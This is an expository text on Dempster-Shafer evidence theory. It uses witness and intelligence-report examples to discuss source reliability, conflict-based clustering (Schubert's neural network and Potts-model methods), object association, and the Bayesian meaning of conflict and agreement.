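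belief = (1 − uⁿ)/(1 + uⁿ⁻ᵐ − uⁿ)

plausibility = 1/(1 + uⁿ⁻ᵐ − uⁿ).

With s = 0.8, Dempster's rule without discounting gives "brown" a belief of 0.992 and a plausibility of 0.994 for four reports of "brown" against one of "not brown".

Dempster's rule already takes the disagreement into account when it revises the probability that each witness is reliable. Either the dissenter is unreliable, with probability 0.2, or the dissenter is reliable and all four others are unreliable, with probability 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00128. Conditional on one of these being true, the dissenter is unreliable with probability 0.2/0.20128 = 0.994. An investigator who discounts the dissenter for disagreeing before applying the rule therefore counts the disagreement twice.

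Cohen (1985), in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, argues the opposite. He gives two intelligence analysts the same masses as Zadeh's doctors and objects that Shafer's theory requires reliability to be assessed as if nobody had seen the reports. The conflict then cannot be used as evidence about the analysts' abilities, although it suggests that the original assessment was mistaken. The objection is correct when the reports put no mass on the whole frame, because this amounts to assuming that both analysts are certainly reliable. It is weaker if the investigator allows for mistakes from the start. If each analyst has an initial reliability of 0.9, the consistent combinations have a total probability of 0.190, and those in which the first analyst is unreliable account for 0.1. The conflict therefore raises the probability that this analyst is unreliable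 from 0.1 to 0.1/0.190 = 0.53.

Large disagreements can reveal that fixed reliabilities are badly wrong. Haenni and Hartmann compare a set of ten positive reports with a set of 1,010 positive and 1,000 negative ones. If each source has a probability s of 0.8 of being reliable, their formula gives the hypothesis a belief above 0.999999 in both cases. But in the larger set at least 1,000 of the 2,010 sources must be unreliable, compared with an expected 402 or so. This gives the investigator reason to doubt the 0.8, the independence of the sources or the assumption that all the reports concern one event. Estimating reliability from disagreement addresses only the first of these doubts.

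### A correct dissenter and copied testimony

Suppose the dissenter among the five witnesses is right. The burglar had red hair, but the four others saw him under a yellow street lamp that made his hair look brown. The reports are the same as before, so every method still gives the dissenter the worst score. Applying one full discount by the degree of falsity before Dempster's rule raises the belief in the wrong answer, "brown", from 0.992 to 0.997.

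Copying has a similar effect. In this example, one witness says "brown" and another says "red", each with strength 0.8. Three people who saw nothing then repeat the first witness's statement. The next table compares the scores before and after the repetition.

| Score | Either witness before copying | "Red" after copying | Each "brown" after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance (Martin) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
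| Degree of falsity (Schubert) | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| ξ (Klein and Colot) | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.13 |

The two original witnesses start with equal values on every score. The copies add no information about the burglar, but they make the "brown" witness look reliable and the "red" one look singular. If the investigator recognises the copies and removes them, Dempster's rule gives "brown" and "red" a belief of 0.444 each.

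A better discounting operation would not help here, because the investigator first has to know which report to discount. *Evidence generalization‑based discounting method* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes one such operation, which moves the discounted mass to partial ignorance instead of total ignorance and so loses less information for the same reduction in conflict.

### Track records and known independence

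A track record can help separate falsity from misplacement. Suppose the four "brown" witnesses are independent and the investigator trusts them. A fifth witness, who is reliable with probability 0.8, says "red". Before reading the reports, the investigator gave each one a probability of 0.1 of concerning another burglary. Assume also that a mistaken witness to this burglary and a reliable witness to another are equally likely to say "red". The two explanations then have these relative weights:

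false: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

misplaced: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

The report is a little more than twice as likely to be false as misplaced. If the fifth witness has instead been right 99% of the time, the weight for a false report is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the weight for a misplaced one is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099, so the report is eleven times as likely to be misplaced. The conflict with a single "brown" report rises from 0.64 to 0.79 because the "red" report is now stronger, even though the "red" report is much less likely to be false.

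Xu, Zhan and Deng (2024), in *Reliability Assessment of Information Sources Based on Random Permutation Set*, measure each source's track record on training cases with known answers. For each case, they take the support that the source gave to the correct answer and subtract the average support it gave to the wrong ones. They add up each source's differences and rescale the totals so that the best source has a reliability of 1 and the worst has 0. The calculation ignores whether sources agree with each other, so an accurate source can score high even if it disagrees with the rest. But the rescaling is too severe for a small group of good witnesses, because it always discards the worst one.

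If the investigator can show that the four "brown" witnesses were independent, in that they never spoke to each other and stood in different places with different lighting, a shared mistake becomes unlikely. The dissenter is then probably mistaken or describing someone else, and the track record can help decide which.

The order of the reports can provide further evidence. Klein and Colot give the example of a weather forecast based on recent reports, in which several reports of rain are followed by several of sunshine. When only one report dissents, the overall conflict is the same whether that report is the oldest or the newest. But a new dissenting report may be the first sign that the weather has changed, and later reports can confirm the change. An investigator who immediately discounts the dissenting report would be slower to notice the change.

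Even a witness's track record depends on matching each report to the right event. If a witness accurately described the burglar at number Two, but somebody checked the description against the man caught at number One, the record will show a mistake the witness didn't make.

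## Pairwise conflict and evidence that reports belong together

Matching every report to the right event also takes a lot of computation. The search that moves one report at a time has to calculate the conflict within whole groups, and combining n simple support functions can produce 2ⁿ products. Ten reports give 1,024 products and thirty give over a billion. A program can merge products that fall on the same set, but a frame with eleven answers still has 2,047 non-empty sets. With 63 reports in six groups, the search has to compare up to 315 possible moves at every step.

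### Replacing the group with its pairs

In the late 1990s, Schubert avoided most of this work by calculating conflict only between pairs. With sᵢ and sⱼ as the strengths of two reports, the method looks for the grouping with the smallest value of

Σ −log(1 − sᵢsⱼ), over all contradictory pairs in the same group.

The terms stay the same throughout the search, so for 63 reports a program calculates 1,953 of them once and then only adds them. In effect, the method replaces the exact factor 1 − c for each group with the product of 1 − sᵢsⱼ over the group's contradictory pairs.

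This is exact for a group of two reports. In larger groups the pairs share witnesses, so the sum can count the same doubt several times. Bengtsson and Schubert describe the result as a slight overestimate of the conflict, which is accurate when the strengths are low or the groups contain few contradictions. Otherwise it can be far too high. Suppose ten witnesses say "brown" and one says "red", each with strength 0.8. The reports are consistent if the "red" witness is unreliable (probability 0.2) or if all ten others are, which adds almost nothing. The exact factor is therefore about 0.2, but the product over the ten contradictory pairs is 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.00004. The product is too small because it multiplies the ten contradictions as if they were independent, when one unreliable witness would explain them all.

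If there were exactly two burglaries, this error would not change the grouping here, because both calculations put the "red" report in a group of its own. The error matters when the number of burglaries is uncertain. The exact calculation favors two burglaries over one only if the prior on two is above 0.2/1.2 = 0.17, but with the product over pairs, a prior of 0.00004 is enough. The four burglary reports show a milder version of the same error. The exact factor for a single group is 0.194, but the product over pairs is 0.44 × 0.52 × 0.58 × 0.70 = 0.093. This lowers the prior needed for a second burglary from 0.25 to 0.14, so an investigator with a prior of 0.2 would conclude that there was one burglary using the exact calculation, but two using the faster product over pairs.

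The approximation can also change the grouping when the number of groups is fixed. Suppose there were two burglaries. Six witnesses say "brown" with strength 0.3, one says "red" with strength 0.8 and one says "fair" with strength 0.95. Two of the three colours must share a group.

| Colours that share a group | Exact weight of conflict | Sum over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| brown and red | 1.22 | 1.65 |
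| red and fair | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| brown and fair | 1.82 | 2.01 |

The exact calculation groups "red" with the six weak reports, while the sum over pairs groups it with "fair". In general, the sum exaggerates the conflict between a report and many others that agree with each other, so using it tends to keep a dissenting report out of a large group.

Comparing reports in pairs can also miss a contradiction. If three witnesses with strengths of 0.8 say "brown or red", "red or fair" and "brown or fair", any two of them can be right, so the sum of the pairwise conflicts is 0. But no colour fits all three statements, and the exact conflict is 0.8³ = 0.512.

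### The neural network and the Potts model

Schubert minimised the sum with a neural network modelled on one that John Hopfield and David Tank had used for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. The network is a grid with a row for each report and a column for each group. Each neuron has an output between 0 and 1, which represents how far the report belongs to the group. The network needs no training, because the conflicts between the reports determine its connections:

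- Neurons in the same column reduce each other's output according to −log(1 − sᵢsⱼ), which drives contradictory reports out of the same group.
- Neurons in the same row also reduce each other's output, so that each report ends up in only one group.

With n groups, every output starts near 1/n, with a little random noise to break the tie between groups. The program then updates the outputs until each row contains a single 1. In one run with 31 reports and five groups, this took 51 rounds and produced a grouping without conflict.

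Bengtsson and Schubert replaced the network with the *Potts model*, which physicists use to describe magnetic materials. Each particle in the model has a spin that can take one of K states, and the system's energy depends on which particles share a state. Bengtsson and Schubert treated reports as particles and groups as states. Two contradictory reports in the same group add −log(1 − sᵢsⱼ) to the energy, so the grouping with the least energy also has the smallest sum over pairs.

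Simulating random changes of state would be slow. Bengtsson and Schubert instead use *mean field theory*, which works with average memberships. Let Vᵢₐ be the degree to which report i belongs to group a, and let Hᵢₐ be the conflict it would meet there, with every other report counted in proportion to its own membership. Leaving out two small correction terms in H, the membership is

Vᵢₐ = exp(−Hᵢₐ/T) / Σ exp(−Hᵢᵦ/T), with the sum over all groups b.

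The temperature T controls how strongly a difference in conflict affects membership. Suppose a report has a conflict of 0.3 with one group and 0.5 with another. Its membership in the first group is 0.55 when T = 1, 0.88 when T = 0.1 and almost 1 when T = 0.01. The program starts at a high temperature, where every report belongs equally to every group. It recalculates the memberships until they settle, lowers the temperature by a fixed percentage, such as 10%, and repeats until nearly every report belongs to one group.

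One correction term favours groups of equal size. Bengtsson and Schubert added it because the program sometimes left a group empty and because they found balanced groupings intuitively appealing. Equal group size is a questionable assumption for witnesses, since a burglary on a busy street may have ten witnesses and another only one. In *Reliable Force Aggregation Using a Refined Evidence Specification from Dempster-Shafer Clustering*, Schubert later adjusted the calculation for the size of each group so that the method could handle unequal groups.

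### How well the faster methods worked

Bengtsson and Schubert compared the methods on the artificial problems described earlier, in which 2ⁿ − 1 reports can form n groups without conflict. The table gives average times in seconds over ten runs on a 150 MHz workstation. The metaconflict (Mcf) shown is exact for the final grouping, although the two faster methods minimised the sum over pairs instead.

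| Groups | Reports | Time, one-move search | Time, network | Time, Potts | Mean Mcf, network | Mean Mcf, Potts | Median Mcf, Potts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 31 | 1.9 | 30 | 0.5 | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 63 | 288 | 109 | 1.9 | 0.398 | 0.115 | 0 |
| 7 | 127 | 76 days (estimate) | 618 | 8.8 | 0.856 | 0.116 | 0 |
| 9 | 511 | – | – | 254 | – | 0.122 | 0.069 |
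| 10 | 1,023 | – | – | 1,290 | – | 0.610 | 0.711 |
| 11 | 2,047 | – | – | 6,630 | – | 0.814 | 0.998 |

A modern computer would be much faster, but the ratios between the methods' running times are still informative. With 127 reports, the Potts method was 70 times as fast as the network and had a much lower metaconflict. Its running time grew roughly as N² log² N, where N is the number of reports.

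The median overall conflict of 0.998 for the largest problem is equivalent to a conflict of about 0.44 in each of the eleven groups. Two contradictory pairs per group would account for this, since such a pair has an average conflict of 0.25 in these tests and 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. A random selection of about 186 reports, roughly the size of each group, would include some 710 contradictory pairs. The method had therefore placed nearly all the reports well, even though the grouping as a whole had a plausibility of only 0.002. The best of the ten runs had no conflict at any size except ten groups, where the conflict was 0.0013.

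An investigator can also use the approximation to find a good starting point for the exact search. Schubert, in *A Neural Network and Iterative Optimization Hybrid for Dempster-Shafer Clustering*, ran the network first and then moved single reports to lower the true metaconflict. For 63 reports, this took 120 seconds and 3.5 extra moves on average, and the mean metaconflict fell from 0.398 to 0.090. In one run, the true metaconflict rose during the second half of the network stage, which Schubert attributes to the network minimising the approximation rather than the true metaconflict. The exact search then corrected the errors.

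The second stage becomes slow as groups grow. With 70 random reports in six groups, it increased the running time from 143 to 268 seconds but cut the mean metaconflict from 0.520 to 0.015. The hybrid found a grouping without conflict in all ten runs with 50 reports, in seven of ten with 60 and in four of ten with 70.

None of these tests measures whether the reports in a group concern the same event. The artificial reports do not come from actual events, and they can be grouped in several ways without conflict. An investigator needs evidence other than conflict to choose between such groupings.

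### Links between reports

Suppose two intelligence reports each describe a military vehicle, and the conflict between the reports suggests that the vehicles belong to different units. Intercepted radio messages between the vehicles would be evidence that they belong to the same unit, which Schubert calls *attracting* evidence. Such evidence has to come from an outside source, since conflict can only count against a grouping.

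Schubert represents the evidence about reports i and j with two simple support functions. One uses their conflict cᵢⱼ and the other uses the strength pᵢⱼ of the outside evidence:

m⁻(i and j do not both belong to this group) = cᵢⱼ, m⁻(Θ) = 1 − cᵢⱼ

m⁺(i and j both belong to this group) = pᵢⱼ, m⁺(Θ) = 1 − pᵢⱼ.

The method combines the conflicts and the links separately. The conflicts give the support against the whole grouping, which is 1 minus the product of 1 − cᵢⱼ over all pairs that share a group. The links count in favour of a group only if they reach every report in it, so a group of three needs at least two of its three possible links to hold. The support for the grouping is the product of the results for all the groups.

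Let F be the combined support for the grouping and A the combined support against it. Dempster's rule without normalisation then gives

m(adequate) = F(1 − A)

m(not adequate) = A(1 − F)

m(undecided) = (1 − F)(1 − A),

with FA left on the empty set. Schubert selects the grouping that minimises

α[1 − m(adequate)] + (1 − α) · m(not adequate).

The weight α is 0 if there is no attracting evidence and 1 if there is no conflict. Otherwise, it depends on the entropy of each kind of evidence, which measures how uncertain and unspecific that evidence is.

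For example, suppose that among four sightings, A to D, only A and B conflict, at 0.3. Radio messages give support of 0.8 for A and B belonging together and 0.5 for C and D. Grouping A with B and C with D gives support of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in favour and 0.3 against, so m(adequate) = 0.28 and m(not adequate) = 0.18. With α = 0.5, the score is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.45. Grouping A with C and B with D avoids the conflict but has no links in its favour, so its score is 0.5. The first grouping is preferred because its score is lower, whereas conflict alone would have separated A and B.

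The same example shows two weaknesses. If nobody had intercepted the messages between C and D, the support for every grouping would be 0, because some reports would have no link in their group. The strong evidence about A and B would then have no effect, and the conflict between them would separate them again. Putting all four sightings in one group also scores 0.45, because the two links reach all four reports, even though no message connects A or B with C or D.

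The weight α also causes difficulty when both links are certain, because the entropy of the attracting evidence is then 0, and so is α. As a result, the grouping that separates A from B ties with the correct one at a score of 0, even though the messages prove that A and B belong together. Schubert reports no experiments with this criterion. A 2004 paper by Schubert adapts the approach to the Potts model.

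A simpler treatment would subtract −log(1 − pᵢⱼ) from the sum over pairs for each link within a group. In the example, keeping A and B together would add 0.357 for their conflict and subtract 1.609 for their link. Each link would count on its own, so missing evidence about C and D would not matter.

Schubert's 2008 method for reports other than simple support functions also uses attraction between pairs. It decomposes the reports and groups their components, including the "inverse" functions, using a generalised weight of conflict, along with weights of attraction that indicate which components came from the same report. The generalised weight of conflict can be negative. For example, an inverse function that cancels support of strength 0.5 for "red" has a mass of −1 on "red" and 2 on the whole frame. Multiplying that −1 by a mass of 0.8 on "brown" gives a conflict of −0.8, so the weight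 of conflict is −log(1 + 0.8) = −0.588.

### Using what is known about a unit

Knowledge of how military units are organised can also help group reports. Two reports of tanks do not contradict each other if a unit has several tanks, but five tanks are too many for a unit that has four. Conflict between pairs cannot express this limit, so Schubert compares groups with *templates*, which list the types and numbers of vehicles in known units.

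The method first groups the reports by pairwise conflict and identifies a core of reports that clearly belong in each group. It then chooses the template that best fits each core and regroups only the remaining reports. Suppose the template has four tanks, the core accounts for three, and two other reports in the group each describe one tank. Only one of the two can stay, so each gets a mass of 1/2 against belonging there. This adds −log(1 − 1/2) = 0.693 to the penalty for keeping it in the group.

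Repeating the calculation here does not in itself count the same evidence twice, as it does when regrouping after discounting, because the templates add new information. The result depends on having the right templates, and a mistake in the core can lead to the wrong template. The extra work makes the running time grow as N³ log² N instead of N² log² N.

### Matching reports to known objects

Sometimes the investigator already has a list of objects and must decide which one each new report describes. Ristic and Smets (2006) developed their conflict-based cost for this problem. If each object receives one report, every group contains only the object's record and that report. The sum of −log(1 − k) over the matched pairs is then exact, without the errors that arise in larger groups.

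In *Global cost of assignment in the TBM framework*, Ristic and Smets (2007) extend the approach to an unknown number of objects and to sensors that can miss an object or report one that is not there. In simulations, their assignment cost performed better than several ad hoc alternatives.

*On the Blackman's Association Problem* reports a less favourable test. In 50,000 simulated runs, a new observation had to be matched to one of two targets, whose records contained random masses on two types. The observation started as an exact copy of the correct target's record, and two versions of the test added noise to it.

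| Method | No noise | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest conflict | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| Lowest metaconflict | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| Smallest distance between masses | 100% | 98% | 92% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so conflict was only moderately useful. But the test favours distance because it defines the correct target as the one whose masses the observation copies. Real sensors differ in how clearly they detect an object, and distance penalises a vague report even when it contradicts nothing.

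Both methods compare descriptions of the objects. *Object Association with Belief Functions, an application with vehicles* (Mercier, Lefèvre and Jolly, 2010) instead starts with direct evidence about whether two observations show the same object. For each pair of objects, one in the current video image and one in the previous image, a mass function divides its mass between "same", "different" and undecided. If Y₁ is an object in the previous image, "same as Y₁" supports that one identity, while "different from Y₁" supports every other identity, including the possibility that the object is new. Mercier and colleagues combine these mass functions without normalisation and convert the result into betting probabilities. They then choose the most probable assignment in which no object has two matches.

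In one of their examples, a single current object might be Y₁ or Y₂.

| Previous object | Same | Different | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Y₂ | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The conflict is 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09, because the current object cannot be both Y₁ and Y₂. The betting probabilities are 0.20 for Y₁, 0.55 for Y₂ and 0.25 for a new object. The method therefore matches the object to Y₂ and classifies Y₁ as disappeared or hidden. The mass on "same" is positive evidence for the match, unlike a low conflict between descriptions.

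The chosen match can depend on whether the calculation starts from the current object or the previous objects. Suppose the evidence about Y₁ is 0.5 "same" and 0.5 undecided, and the evidence about Y₂ is 0.7 "same" and 0.3 "different". If the calculation starts from the current object, the match is Y₂, with a probability of 0.54. If it starts from the previous objects, the match is Y₁, because matching Y₁ and not Y₂ scores 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.225, against 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175 for the reverse. The two calculations divide the undecided mass differently when converting it to betting probabilities.

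*Optimal object association from pairwise evidential mass functions* looks for the most plausible set of matches as a whole, which avoids having to choose a side. In this example, the plausibility before normalisation is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 for matching Y₁, 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for matching Y₂, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for matching neither, so the result is Y₂. The paper finds the best set by linear programming and reports experiments with sensors on vehicles.

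Mercier and colleagues tested their method on 130 seconds of video from a camera behind a car's windscreen. They identified 75 objects by hand in about 3,250 images, which gave 6,800 matches to check. The evidence came from changes in each object's estimated distance and angle, and it was very noisy. The estimated distance to an object could change by 20 metres between images 0.04 seconds apart. The method could also decline to make a match, for a set penalty. At every penalty above 0, it made more correct matches than an older combination rule that kept mass only on single objects and on the whole frame. The two starting points led to different decisions in less than 1% of cases. The test is good evidence that the method works for matching objects between consecutive images, but witness reports rarely include such frequent measurements of position.

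### Groups that do not represent events

Evidential clustering also connects conflict with groups, but its aims are to discover groups in data and assess how uncertain each object's membership is (Denœux, 2016, *Evidential Clustering*). EVCLUS, a method that Denœux and Marie-Hélène Masson published in 2004, starts with a measure of how dissimilar each pair of objects is. It gives each object a mass function over the possible groups and adjusts the masses until the conflict between any two objects matches their dissimilarity as closely as possible. Denœux, in *Belief functions in classification and clustering*, calls the resulting set of mass functions a *credal partition*.

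Mercier and colleagues explain that this works because the conflict between two objects' mass functions is the belief that they belong to different classes. If two objects have a dissimilarity of 1, EVCLUS can assign them to separate groups with certainty, which gives a conflict of 1. An object halfway between them can have a mass of 0.5 on each group, so its conflict with both is 0.5. But with only two groups, adding a second object identical to the middle one prevents a perfect fit. The two middle objects have a dissimilarity of 0, but their mass functions have a conflict of 0.5, which is another effect of auto-conflict.

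Schubert's method starts with masses from the witnesses and keeps them fixed while the program searches for groups. EVCLUS instead produces masses as its result, and these describe group membership rather than what happened at an event.

Other methods handle reports that all answer the same question. They group the reports that agree, combine the reports within each group, perhaps weaken each group's result, and then combine the results. Zhou, Martin and Pan assume that most sources are reliable, so their rule for large numbers of sources gives an opinion more weight when more sources share it.

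Suppose eight witnesses say "brown" and two say "red", each with strength 0.8. Combining the reports within each group gives "brown" a strength of almost 1 and "red" a strength of 0.96. If the investigator discounts each group by multiplying its strength by its share of the witnesses, the strengths become 0.80 and 0.19. Dempster's rule then gives a belief of 0.76 in "brown" and 0.05 in "red".

This answer may be sensible if all ten witnesses saw the same burglar, but if there were two burglars, the last two steps would discard most of the evidence about the second. Schubert's method would stop after combining the reports within each group, leaving a belief of almost 1 in "brown" for one burglar and 0.96 in "red" for the other.

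## Whether conflict is evidence of a wrong grouping

Sorting a "brown" report and a "red" report into separate groups treats their contradiction as a sign that the witnesses saw different burglars. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Reports about different events contradict each other more often than reports about the same event.
2. The conflict coefficient k measures how strongly two reports contradict each other.
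3. Therefore, k supports "these reports concern different events" to degree k.

For these reasons, Schubert considered conflict an "obvious choice" for separating reports. Each step in this reasoning is right in some cases and wrong in others, and determining how much of the conclusion still holds requires a probability model.

### The argument step by step

The premise that reports about different events conflict more often than reports about the same event is most convincing for positions, because sightings of different submarines will often be too far apart for a single vessel. It is less convincing for hair color. If two brown-haired brothers robbed the two shops, reports about different burglaries would contradict each other no more often than reports about one. A "brown" report and a "red" report at Baker Street would still give k = 0.32, but that would prove only that a witness had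 made a mistake, not whether both had seen the same brother.

The value of k measures contradiction well for simple support functions, but not for sources that divide their mass among several answers, because two identical reports from such sources can have a positive k.

The conclusion has its own justification, similar to the one for Betty and the fallen tree. Both witnesses are reliable with probability k, and if they are, they must have seen different burglars, because they name different colours. At least one witness is unreliable with probability 1 − k, and then the contradiction doesn't show whether they saw the same burglar. So k goes to "different events" and 1 − k to the whole frame.

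Counting the mass of k towards "different events" works only if different burglars can have different hair. In the case of the two brothers, the witnesses cannot both be reliable under either grouping, so the investigator has to discard that mass instead.

### Two witnesses and n hair colours

Suppose a burglar is equally likely to have any of n hair colours, and the colours of different burglars are independent. Two witnesses are independently reliable with probabilities r₁ and r₂. A reliable witness names the true colour, and an unreliable one names one of the n colours at random.

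If the witnesses saw different burglars, each is equally likely to name any of the n colours, so every pair of statements, such as "brown" and "red", has a probability of 1/n².

If they saw the same burglar, the probability depends on whether they agree:

- *They name different colours.* They cannot both be reliable. In all other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − r₁r₂, at least one witness is guessing, and the pair of statements has a probability of 1/n². The result is (1 − r₁r₂)/n².
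- *They name the same colour.* If both are reliable, they name it whenever it is the true one, which adds r₁r₂/n. The other cases again add (1 − r₁r₂)/n².

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the statements if they concern the same burglar, divided by their probability if they concern different burglars. Dividing by 1/n² gives

disagreement: 1 − r₁r₂

agreement: 1 + (n − 1)r₁r₂.

The ratio favours different burglars if it is below 1 and the same burglar if it is above 1. The next table uses ten colours and assumes the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand.

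| r₁ and r₂ | k if they disagree | Ratio, disagreement | Ratio, agreement | Probability of different burglars, disagreement | Probability of different burglars, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 8.29 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 6.76 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 3.88 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

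The ratio for disagreement is exactly 1 − k. This supports Schubert's method, because the metaconflict multiplies the plausibility of grouping two contradictory reports by the same number. When the reports agree, however, the conflict between simple support functions is 0, so the metaconflict multiplies that plausibility by 1, while the ratio for two witnesses with reliabilities of 0.8 is 6.76.

### Support of k is not a probability of k

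In both the 1993 and 1996 papers, Schubert describes the conflict between two intelligence reports as the probability that they refer to different submarines. The Baker Street witnesses show why this wording is wrong. If the investigator starts with even odds, their contradiction raises the probability of different burglars from 0.5 to

1/(1 + 0.68) = 0.595.

If k were the probability, it would be 0.32. The witnesses' contradiction would have made the investigator *more* confident that both saw the same man.

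In general, if d is the prior probability of different events, their probability after a disagreement is

d/(1 − (1 − d)k).

This equals k only when d is k/(1 + k), which is 0.24 for the Baker Street reports. Treating k as a probability would also make it certain that reports with no conflict (k = 0) concern the same event, which is absurd. Schubert rejects that conclusion elsewhere, writing that a zero conflict is "no indication at all".

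The 1996 paper also contains the more careful claim that higher conflict makes it less credible that reports belong together. The model supports this claim, and it also supports treating k as a mass, as in the metaconflict. Suppose the investigator puts 0.32 on "different burglars" and 0.68 on the whole frame, and combines this with the even prior. A mass of 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16 falls on a contradiction, and normalisation gives "different burglars" 0.5/0.84 = 0.595, the same as Bayes' theorem. So the third step of the argument is correct in this model if "supports to degree k" refers to a mass that the investigator still has to combine with a prior.

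### Why agreement must count if disagreement does

If reports about different events disagree more often than reports about the same event, conflict is evidence of a wrong grouping. But the same premise implies that reports about the same event agree more often. Agreement is then evidence that reports concern the same event, so a method that uses conflict for this reason cannot consistently ignore agreement.

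The table's second row shows the cost of ignoring it. With even odds, two witnesses with reliabilities of 0.8 disagree with probability 0.612, which lowers the probability of a single burglar to 0.265. They agree with probability 0.388, which raises it to 0.871. The average is

0.612 × 0.265 + 0.388 × 0.871 = 0.5,

as it should be, because an investigator can't expect a change of opinion in a particular direction before hearing the evidence. Someone who counts only conflict would stay at 0.5 after an agreement, so the average would be 0.36. They could predict before hearing either witness that their belief in a single burglar would fall on average, even if there was only one. This bias adds to the tendency of conflict minimisation to split groups.

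A conflict of 0 doesn't always mean agreement, though. "Brown-haired" and "limping" are compatible, but if brown-haired burglars limp no more often than others, the two statements are no evidence that the witnesses saw the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a measure that separates these cases. Tomoji Shogenji proposed it in 1999 for how well two propositions A and B fit together:

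C = P(A and B) / (P(A) · P(B)).

It is 0 for contradictory statements, 1 for unrelated ones and above 1 when each makes the other more likely. For two witnesses who both name one of n equally likely colours, C is n. The likelihood ratio for the same event then has a single formula:

1 + r₁r₂(C − 1).

This assumes that an unreliable witness makes each statement as often as it is true of burglars in general. The conflict coefficient only distinguishes C = 0 from all other values, so it is the same for two witnesses who both mention a rare feature as for two whose statements are unrelated.

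Philosophers developed such measures for a different purpose, to find out whether a more coherent set of statements is more likely to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Erik Olsson, proved that no measure of coherence guarantees this, even when the witnesses are independent and equally reliable. Those results do not count against the formula above, because statements can concern the same event without being true.

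### Agreement on something unusual

Under the same assumption about errors, agreement on a rare colour is much stronger evidence than agreement on a common one. Suppose 60% of burglars have brown hair and 2% have red hair, and both witnesses are reliable with probability 0.8. If both say "brown", the ratio is only 1.43, since two different burglars could easily both have brown hair. If both say "red", the ratio is 32.

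*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, makes a similar point about testimony that would clear a defendant. A court may suspect that a single witness invented an unusual story. But two independent witnesses are unlikely to invent the same one, so their testimonies strengthen each other and the court should evaluate them together. *Testimony* (2003) calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning. Several independent witnesses can inspire more confidence in an initially implausible report than in an initially plausible one.

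The size of this effect depends on how witnesses make mistakes. Suppose an unreliable witness chooses among ten colours with equal probability, regardless of how rare each one is. Two reports of red hair then have a ratio of 10.7 instead of 32, because some of the agreement could come from guessing. For green hair, found on one burglar in a thousand, the ratio drops to 2.5. Two "green" reports are still slightly more likely to concern one burglar than two, but it's quite possible that both witnesses are wrong.

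Philosophers have argued over the related question of whether a less probable statement deserves more confidence once two witnesses agree on it. Olsson objected to parts of L. Jonathan Cohen's account of corroborating testimony, and later rejected a defence of Cohen by Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues. Rarity has a clearer effect in the grouping problem. Suppose two witnesses each report a red-haired burglar, and neither is mistaken. If they saw different burglars, two people must have red hair, but if they saw the same man, only one must. The rarity of red hair therefore counts twice against "different burglars" and only once against "the same burglar".

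### What agreement reveals about the witnesses

Agreement can also raise an investigator's trust in the witnesses. In *A defense of Columbo* (2010), witnesses report the colours of balls drawn from a box. When a second witness also reports white, the probability that the first witness told the truth rises from 85% to 95%. A third witness then reports black, which lowers the probability for both earlier witnesses to 83%.

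In the Baker Street example, the size of this effect depends on whether the reports concern the same burglar. The next table gives the probability that the first witness is reliable, assuming a prior probability of 0.8 for each witness and ten equally likely colours.

| Statements | Known to be the same burglar | Even odds | Known to be different burglars |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
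| They disagree | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

If the investigator is certain that both witnesses saw the same burglar, their disagreement almost halves the first witness's reliability. If the odds are even that they saw the same burglar, it falls only to 0.71, because the contradiction is also evidence that they saw different ones. Methods that estimate reliability from disagreement treat the grouping as certain, so they lower reliability too much whenever the grouping is uncertain.

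Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, calculate the effect on belief in the statements themselves. They take several independent sources that are better than chance but not perfect. Let p be the probability that a source reports something true, and q the probability that it reports the same thing when it is false. If m sources all make a statement with a prior probability of a, its probability becomes

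a/(a + (1 − a)xᵐ), where x = q/p.

The earlier figure of 0.93 for two witnesses who both say "brown" comes from the same calculation, which assumes that all the sources describe the same thing. If the second witness saw a different burglar, the second report should not change the probability for the first burglar.

All of this requires each witness to have some credibility. The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement between independent witnesses can make their story highly probable even if each is fairly unreliable, but not if they have no credibility at all. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that agreement was enough even then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson later proved Lewis right under the standard definition of independence, by which one witness's statement doesn't affect the probability of the other's once the facts are fixed. If neither report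 alone changes the probability of a statement, the two together don't change it either. Likewise, if r₁ is 0 in the grouping model, both likelihood ratios are 1, so neither agreement nor disagreement with a witness who always guesses is evidence about the number of burglars.

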